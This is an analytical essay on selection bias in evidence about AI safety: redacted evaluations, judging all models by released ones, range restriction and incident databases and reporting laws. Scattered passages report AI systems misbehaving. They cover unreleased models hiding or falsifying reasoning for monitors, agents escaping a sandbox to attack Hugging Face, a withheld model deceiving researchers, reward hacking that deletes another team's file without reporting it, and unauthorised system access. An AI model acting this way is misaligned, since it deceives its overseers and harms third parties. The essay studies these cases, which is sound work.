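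The terms are more alike than the companies' different reputations for openness in this area might suggest. Both companies can keep evidence out of the reports, but both let evaluators tell readers when the omission matters. Dye's model suggests that this right is valuable because readers can allow for missing evidence if they know about it, whereas readers of an ordinary system card may not know that any is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the arrangement.

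OpenAI's terms are tighter in two other respects. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations matter because employees point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Neither company claims that its terms are final, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no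 standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The first results suggest that the right to redact matters in practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. By November, METR could freely share the broad conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

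That reason may well be sincere, but it also means Milgrom's argument doesn't apply. If a company would redact the same evidence whether it was reassuring or alarming, readers can't treat the redaction as bad news. They have to rely on METR's judgement instead, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. A few weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to depend on opaque judgement of this kind.

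Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full report. This restriction applies to good and bad results alike, but it could still favour good ones indirectly. If OpenAI keeps a model internal partly because the model looks unsafe, the results that Transluce can't publish will tend to be the worse ones.

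## Why released models are not a fair sample

The results that Transluce can't publish are part of a larger gap in the public record. Nearly everything outsiders know about how AI models behave comes from models that companies chose to release. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that got through a filter. The best-known example is about bombers in the Second World War.

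### Wald's aircraft

In the popular version of the story, officers show the statistician Abraham Wald where returning bombers have bullet holes and propose adding armour where the holes are densest. Wald tells them to armour the places with no holes, because planes hit there didn't come back. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds only two sources for his work on aircraft damage: his memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a memoir by Allen Wallis. It treats details found in neither as unsupported.

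Wald wrote the memoranda at Columbia University during World War II. They circulated only as copies until the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, but analysts had already applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars. The method is more useful than the anecdote because it uses data from planes that survived their hits to estimate how dangerous a hit was.

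Suppose that 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. The returning planes carry 102 hits between them, and not one of those hits brought a plane down. In the simplest case, enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and a plane survives each hit with the same probability, *q*. The 32 planes that came back with one hit are then a fraction *q* of all the planes that would have taken exactly one hit if nothing could shoot them down. For two hits the fraction is *q*², and so on. Since 80 planes did not come back unhit,

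*32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80*

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had a 15% chance of bringing the plane down.

Wald also considered planes whose parts differ in vulnerability. Suppose the engines make up 20% of the plane's surface but have only 10% of the holes on returning planes, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85. If enemy fire hits the whole surface evenly, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 10/20, or about 43%, compared with 96% for a hit anywhere else. The legend's logic is right, but the calculation needs an assumption about where the missing planes were hit.

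It also needs the number of planes that took off, which the air force had. But outsiders seldom know how many models an AI company has trained, how many it held back, or why.

### Judging all models by the public ones

Suppose a developer has the batch of 1,000 models from the earlier examples and releases only the 90 that pass both check A and check B. As before, 90% of the released models are safe, but only 19 of the other 910 (2%) are. If the developer's staff use some of the unreleased models in their own work, they can learn almost nothing about their risk from the good record of the released ones.

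Companies use unreleased models, and some are stronger than any public model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources also say that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

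The sources are themselves a selected group, because worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Two dozen of them can't show how common the worry is. The claim about stronger models has better support than the claims about hidden reasoning, which rest on what the sources told Mills. She notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

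OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. A check before release protects the public from how a model behaves as a product, but not from what it does inside the company. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped their offline environment and attacked the site. A safety record limited to released models would omit this attack.

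A company may also hold a model back because it is unfinished or too expensive to run, so unreleased models aren't always less safe. The direction of the error is clearer for capability. Companies have their newest models before the public does, so anyone who judges how capable AI is by public models will tend to underestimate it.

### How a gate can make a good test look bad

Suppose researchers test whether a safety test predicts how models behave in use by comparing released models' scores with their later records, and they find little correlation. Selecting models for release by their scores could produce this result even if the test is good, so the researchers may wrongly conclude that it is poor. If a developer releases only models with high scores, the released models all have similar scores, and differences in behaviour that are unrelated to the test will dominate. Statisticians call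 this range restriction.

Let X be the test score and Y later behaviour, with higher values meaning safer. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all models, and their correlation is r. If the relationship is a straight line, then

*Y = rX + e*

where e is everything about behaviour that the score doesn't predict, with variance 1 − r². A gate that depends only on the score changes the variance of X to some value v, but leaves the slope r and the variance of e alone. Among released models, the covariance of X and Y is rv and the variance of Y is 1 − r² + r²v, which gives

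*correlation among released models = r√v / √(1 − r² + r²v)*

If the scores are normally distributed, v is 0.36 when the top half of models get through and 0.17 when only the top tenth do, as in the earlier example with a minimum total score. The table shows how this filtering affects a test whose correlation with later behaviour is 0.6. It gives average scores and behaviour in standard deviations above the average for all models.

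| Models released | Correlation among them | Average test score | Average behaviour | Share from the worst-behaved tenth of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Top half | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 2.1% |
| Top tenth | 0.29 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.2% |

A stricter gate blocks more badly behaved models, but it also makes the safety test look less predictive among the models that are released. When only the top tenth get through, the gate keeps out nearly all of the worst-behaved models, yet the correlation falls by half. With 20 released models, a conventional significance test would miss the correlation of 0.41 more than half the time, and the correlation of 0.29 about three times in four. A developer who dropped the safety test because the correlation looked weak would lose a useful filter, since the filtering itself weakened the correlation.

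The slope is a better guide than the correlation. It stays at 0.6 in every row, so a released model that scores one standard deviation higher still behaves 0.6 standard deviations better on average. But the slope is hard to measure precisely when the scores are so close together.

A test can fail to predict anything because it is weak, not only because of range restriction. A test with a true correlation of 0.3 would show a correlation of about 0.19 among the top half of models, and with a small sample it would be impossible to tell whether a weak result came from a strict gate or a weak test. There are good reasons to expect that some tests are weak. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass–fail rates as their main or only measure, which ignores how bad each failure is. They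 also calculate that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use, after accounting for how common the dangerous situations are.

The formula also assumes that the gate acts on the test score itself. If the developer chose models mainly for other reasons, the released models' test scores will still vary a good deal, and range restriction can explain much less.

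### How much variation the gates leave

Researchers can measure the spread of scores among released models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It defines cheating as reward hacking, which includes crossing a boundary to finish a job. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

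The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. These are some of the results for 20 public models in December 2026:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
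| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Companies released some models that cheated in under 1% of runs and others that cheated in more than half, so their release criteria can't have required a consistently low rate of cheating on tasks like these. If an earlier test failed to predict cheating across all 20 models, range restriction would therefore be a poor explanation.

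The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their rates range from 0.8% to about 8%. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers most of that range, so chance is a more plausible explanation for the differences among these seven than for those in the full sample. Researchers who studied only these seven, perhaps to compare the best models, would be unlikely to find out what makes a model cheat.

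Models also rank differently on different types of safety. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than their rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Faisal reports that they were among the hardest to attack through indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A gate can therefore screen out one danger well and another poorly, so a model's rank on one safety test is weak evidence of its rank on another.

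Gray Swan says it publishes every result, keeps its test questions private and runs each new release through its benchmarks. This addresses selective publication, but its tracker still includes only models that someone decided to release. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### False trade-offs between capability and safety

A company may in effect release only models whose combined score for capability and safety is high enough. Its managers might accept some extra risk from a very capable model, for example, and release a less capable one if it is especially safe. This kind of filter makes unrelated traits look like a trade-off. Even if capability and safety are unrelated across all the models the company trains, their correlation among released models will be −0.47 if the top half by combined score are released, and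 −0.71 if only the top tenth are.

Formal safety policies tend to work the other way, by requiring stronger safeguards for models that could do more damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, assesses how close the models come to the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and describes the safeguards. If a developer releases a model only when its safety exceeds its capability by some margin, the filter acts on the difference between the scores instead of their sum. The false correlation then has the same size but the opposite sign, +0.47 for the top half and +0.71 for the top tenth. Capable models would look safer only because the company had held back the capable ones that weren't safe.

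A real release decision may combine the two rules, and different companies may weight them differently. A correlation among public models is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how the companies chose which models to release.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, provides the best-known data on this question. It combined each model's results on standard capability benchmarks into a single score, then compared that score with safety benchmark results across dozens of language models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including ones on truthfulness and ethics, rose strongly with capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Some benchmarks did not follow this pattern, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge.

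Requiring a minimum combined score for capability and safety pushes the correlation between them down, so it can't have created the positive correlations. Requiring more safety from more capable models could have created them, but the sample included many openly available models from a time when few developers applied such a rule. I think the simpler explanation, that some safety benchmarks reward general knowledge and reasoning, is mostly right.

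The later review by Yu and colleagues helps explain why the sign of the correlation varies. They point out that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but people could judge it less safe because it can produce dangerous material that GPT-2 can't. A benchmark that counts mistakes will tend to favour the more capable model, while one that measures the potential for harm will tend to favour the weaker one. They also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen risks. So even a correct correlation between capability and benchmark scores may be little evidence about dangers that nobody has written a test for.

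Measurement can also create a false trade-off between capability and safety, even without a filter. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have a skill it lacks. Cheating would then raise the model's capability score and lower its safety score, making capable models look less safe than they are.

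Recent comparisons within single companies don't show a consistent trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden cyberattacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The Institute ran these tests in simulations before release, with the model's cyber safeguards off, to see what it would attempt. OpenAI released the model anyway, which may have been reasonable because users get it with the safeguards on. Still, the release shows that a worse result on a safety test doesn't always stop a company from releasing a model.

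### When a gate earns the reassurance

The good record of released models can be accurate despite survivorship bias. In the example with 1,000 models, the 90 released ones really are safer than the rest, and people who use only released models benefit from the gate. In the range-restriction table, the top tenth of models scored 1.76 standard deviations above average on the test and behaved 1.05 standard deviations better than average in use. More than half of their apparent advantage was real, and the rest was luck.

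OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a gate has worked in this way. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The absence of such a model makes a trade-off between capability and safety harder to see, although users were better off without it.

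Seven weeks later OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra later recorded the lowest rate of cheating on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's own tests might not have been enough to show that the model had improved, since the company could have kept training it until it passed. Gray Swan's result is better evidence because the questions are private and an outside company ran the test.

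It is still unclear how much of the low rate is due to the gate. OpenAI may have corrected the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, or GPT-6.2 Astra may have been better for unrelated reasons. Running the withheld model on the same 25 scenarios would help settle this. If it cheated in 30% of runs, withholding it spared users a good deal of misbehaviour. If it cheated in 1%, either the gate stopped it for faults that this benchmark doesn't detect, or the model had learned to behave well during testing.

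## What counts of reported AI incidents measure

Gray Swan's benchmark measures how models behave in staged scenarios. Outsiders rely largely on public databases of AI incidents for evidence of harm in real use, and monthly counts in these databases have been rising. The increase could mean that AI does more harm per use, but it could also come entirely from more people using AI or from people reporting more of the harm.

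### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six stages that a harm must get through before it appears in a public database:

- detection: someone can notice the harm
- attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI
- recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives
- disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it
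- capture: the database picks up the report
- scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident

Each stage loses some cases, and the losses compound. The table tracks 1,000 cases of each of two kinds of harm, using invented rates. In the first, a chatbot gives an American user the kind of shocking answer that spreads on social media. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country unfairly lowers the scores of everyone in certain postcodes. Mengesha and colleagues give similar examples of incidents that are very likely and very unlikely to reach a database.

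| Stage | Chatbot cases that pass | Chatbot cases left | Credit cases that pass | Credit cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 90% | 810 | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | 90% | 729 | 60% | 120 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 583 | 30% | 36 |
| Capture | 80% | 467 | 50% | 18 |
| Scope | 95% | 443 | 90% | 16 |

The chatbot cases are less than three times as likely as the credit cases to pass any single stage, but they are 27 times as likely to pass all six. If the credit-scoring harm were ten times as common as the chatbot harm, the database would still contain fewer than half as many credit cases as chatbot cases (162 against 443). Fixing the reporting stage alone would close only a small part of the gap. If someone reported every credit case on record, 54 of the 1,000 would reach the database instead of 16.

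Each percentage applies only to cases that passed the previous stage, so multiplying them is valid even if the stages are related. With the real rates, analysts could weight each entry to make up for the missing ones, but they seldom know those rates. One of the few available figures is for disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

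Some harms may never become a distinct event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children from three public collections. According to the paper, these collections favour sudden and alarming events, and probably undercount slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion. All the accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from the children themselves.

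### Incidents that only the developer can detect

A harm can go undetected even when it leaves a written record. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

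The false tip therefore took 81 days to come to light, although the police site had a copy all along. The site had no sign that an AI model had written the tip, and only Anthropic could have known.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of similar behaviour, such as working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to discuss their case publicly, but a database that relies on news reports would have much less information about the others.

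The number of incidents a developer finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed.

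Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as these. This is fairly strong evidence that its logs contain few others. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so the search could have missed any kind of misbehaviour that Claude doesn't recognise.

### Two databases and how they fill up

The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in reports, mostly news articles. Human editors sort these into incidents, which the database defines as alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system is implicated. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had 1,460 incidents, built from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, and the rest came from an unknown number of anonymous people. Most contributors submit articles they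 happen to come across, though some also search for them. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on what a small group of people read.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about events involving AI, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

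The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so articles published further apart can become separate incidents even if they describe the same event. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement a year later might count as three incidents. The monitor also picks up articles about general patterns rather than particular incidents, such as a feature on the dangers of chatbots.

The monitor has more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. The two probably draw on many of the same sources, so much of the gap must come from how they collect and separate reports. Mengesha and colleagues still consider the count in either database a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported.

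### Three quantities in one count

Leaving aside duplicates and false reports, the number of incidents in a database is a product:

*reported incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that get reported*

Exposure is the amount of use during which a harm could have occurred. Suppose a chatbot's exposure triples, better safeguards halve the harm per use, and media attention doubles the share of harms that people report. Reported incidents will triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each use has become half as dangerous. Someone who looked only at the count might think the chatbot had become three times as dangerous.

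If the share of harms that get reported stays constant, it cancels out when analysts compare two years, even if it is low. Mengesha and colleagues therefore focus on changes over time rather than absolute levels. The comparison is misleading if the share changes, as it might when one shocking case prompts journalists to look for others.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to allow for changes in public attention, which it measures using Google search trends. It also corrects for reporting delays. Databases usually record when a report appeared, which can be months after the event, so the most recent months tend to look safer than they were. The paper measures exposure with whatever figures are available. These are miles driven for driverless cars, but for deepfakes they are based on how many GitHub users have starred the main open-source tools, which is a much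 weaker guide to use.

The adjustment can work well when the data are good, as they are for driverless cars in the United States. Companies must report certain crashes to the national road-safety regulator, so the share that go unreported should be small and fairly stable. In Mengesha and colleagues' analysis, reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

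The mileage in that calculation is less certain than the number of crashes. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the 2025 mileage by scaling up figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these estimates would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that driving became safer per mile holds with either estimate.

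### Chatbots and self-harm

Nobody is required to report most AI harms, and exposure to them is harder to measure than miles driven. For their main example, Mengesha and colleagues use conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 were ones where the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them.

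In the OECD monitor, entries matching this question rose from eight to 77. Most of them covered actual self-harm, lawsuits about it, or the general tendency of chatbots to respond badly. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. Four cases are too few to establish a trend. If each had been equally likely to fall in either year, there would have been a 31% chance of at least three falling in 2025.

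The AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A language model estimated how many harms each entry described, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote harm. The count for 2025 could be three, 12, 77 or more than 10,000, depending on the database and the method.

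Even the largest of these misses most of the relevant conversations, because news outlets rarely report a bad reply unless someone is physically harmed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated the number of conversations directly, in three steps.

They first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot in a given week. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. They divided the number of American users by OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to 60%. The resulting estimate rose from 34 million to 243 million.

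Next they estimated exposure. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gave estimates of 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Finally, they used OpenAI's published comparisons of its models to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly. They put this at 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated that model. Applied to all chatbots, these rates gave the following totals:

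| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per use | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per use fell to a little over half its earlier level, while total harm grew. (The paper gives the ratio as 0.55 but prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7.) Mengesha and colleagues classify this combination as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. A problem with this label can still be large and growing.

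The most important assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for other chatbots. By May 2026 Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular, so the estimate applies the results of the one company that disclosed them to those that didn't. If a third of the conversations in 2025 took place on other chatbots, and these still responded badly 60% of the time, the total for 2025 would be about 5.1 million harmful responses instead of 4 million. Harm per use would still have fallen, but by much less, to 42%, or 0.7 of its 2024 level.

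An average can also hide a group for which things got worse. Most of the widely reported suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Services that offer chatbot characters are popular with teenagers, and the characters are often designed to agree with users. These services are much smaller than ChatGPT, so even a large increase in harm on them would barely affect the total.

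The response rates are uncertain even for ChatGPT. OpenAI measured them on conversations that it described as challenging, so bad responses may be rarer in ordinary conversations, and both yearly totals may be too high. OpenAI published no data for models before GPT-4o and reported some results only as charts or relative changes. Models may also respond worse as a conversation gets longer.

The fall in harm per use from 60% to 33% comes entirely from these rates, which OpenAI measured on its own models. The number of users and the 0.15% figure affect exposure and harm equally, so if they are wrong by the same factor in both years, harm per use doesn't change. The calculation shows that news coverage can rise sharply while harm per use falls, but it isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

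Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025. Under the paper's assumptions, there were about 133,000 harmful responses in January 2024 and about 126,000 in December 2025. The yearly total rose by two thirds, but the monthly number ended about where it started, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a spike that has already reversed from a steady rise.

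The paper gives its own classification a weight of only 58.6%, with 9.8% on the possibility that harm per use was rising along with exposure and 31.6% on "unclassifiable". To calculate these weights, it assumes a 95% chance that each harm estimate is within a factor of two of the truth and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. With those margins alone, there is about an 82% chance that harm per use fell by more than 5%. The paper then moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction of the trend is uncertain.

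The margins are rough judgements. The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the harm estimates are the exposure estimates multiplied by the response rates. The 58.6% is best read as moderate confidence, and its decimal place is not meaningful.

For deliberate harms, analysts may have no usable estimate of exposure, because attackers don't announce their attempts and targets seldom report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were becoming more successful. In the data for the year to October 2025, about 96% of the recorded security incidents at such firms were confirmed data breaches. The share is probably that high because firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators, who supply much of the data, mainly after a breach. It therefore doesn't show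 that attacks on large banks almost always succeed. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't support a classification.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting made the crash figures usable, and several governments now require reports of AI incidents too. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
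|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, in draft guidance | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
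| What the public will see | No duty to publish the reports | Anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027 | No duty to publish the reports |
| Status | Postponed for high-risk systems | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The EU's law has the widest reach on paper, since it covers systems used in fields such as employment and education as well as the most powerful models. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment left the Act's general start date of August 2026 in place, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), so it is unclear how many incidents companies will report for high-risk systems in the meantime. The deadlines in the table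 come from AI CERTs' summary of draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025.

Even when the reports arrive, they will go to different authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine them or share them with the public. The July amendment will centralise reporting a little by having the EU's AI Office receive serious-incident reports for some systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

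California's and New York's reporting rules cover only a handful of developers and a narrow set of events, mainly catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local reports that California said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026). That attack, the best-known AI incident of the summer, passed the first five of the six stages but was excluded at the sixth because it was out of scope.

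According to the National Law Review, the California deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A company that discovered a January incident in August would still have 15 days to report it. The law therefore does much less to improve detection than disclosure, and a company that searches its logs less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report.

The public will not see most of the incident reports California does receive. CalMatters (2025) reports that they cannot be obtained through public records requests, and that even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted. New York's law will create an office in its Department of Financial Services to collect reports. Each report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York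 Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The rules may soon change again. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans in response to alarm over incidents with rogue AI, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

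Broader rules would make the data more complete but make counts harder to compare over time. If California lowered its threshold so that attacks like the one on Hugging Face qualified, reported incidents would rise even if AI systems behaved as before. California's first yearly summary, due on January 1, 2027, will have no earlier year to compare with. Unless it also includes usage figures for the models, readers of the second summary won't be able to tell whether a higher count reflects more dangerous models or only heavier use.

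## False patterns among reported incidents

Besides counting the incidents in a database, people compare them to find out which companies cause the worst harm or what usually goes wrong. These comparisons can mislead even if reporting habits never change, because the features that people compare also affect which incidents get into the database.

### Severe incidents and famous developers

Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 incidents. Of these, 20% are severe and 20% involve a famous developer, and the two features are unrelated. Journalists tend to write about an incident if it is severe or the developer is famous. A database built from their articles records 60% of the incidents with both features, 50% of those with only one, and 1% of those with neither.

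| Developer and severity | Incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, severe | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Famous, mild | 1,600 | 50% | 800 |
| Other, severe | 1,600 | 50% | 800 |
| Other, mild | 6,400 | 1% | 64 |

In the database, 23% of the famous developers' incidents are severe (240 of 1,040), compared with 93% of other developers' incidents (800 of 864). The true rate is 20% for both groups. This is Berkson's paradox again, with a selection odds ratio of 0.024. Someone who trusted the database might conclude that small developers are reckless and need stricter rules.

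The false difference arises because the database is missing 99% of the mild incidents at obscure companies. If it recorded 10% of them instead of 1%, the figure for the other developers would drop from 93% to 56%. The difference would disappear if it recorded about 42% of them.

Famous developers account for 23% of the severe incidents in the same database, close to the true 20%, because the database records severe incidents at similar rates for famous developers and others. However, famous developers account for 93% of the recorded mild incidents. Comparisons between companies are therefore more reliable when they use only the severe incidents.

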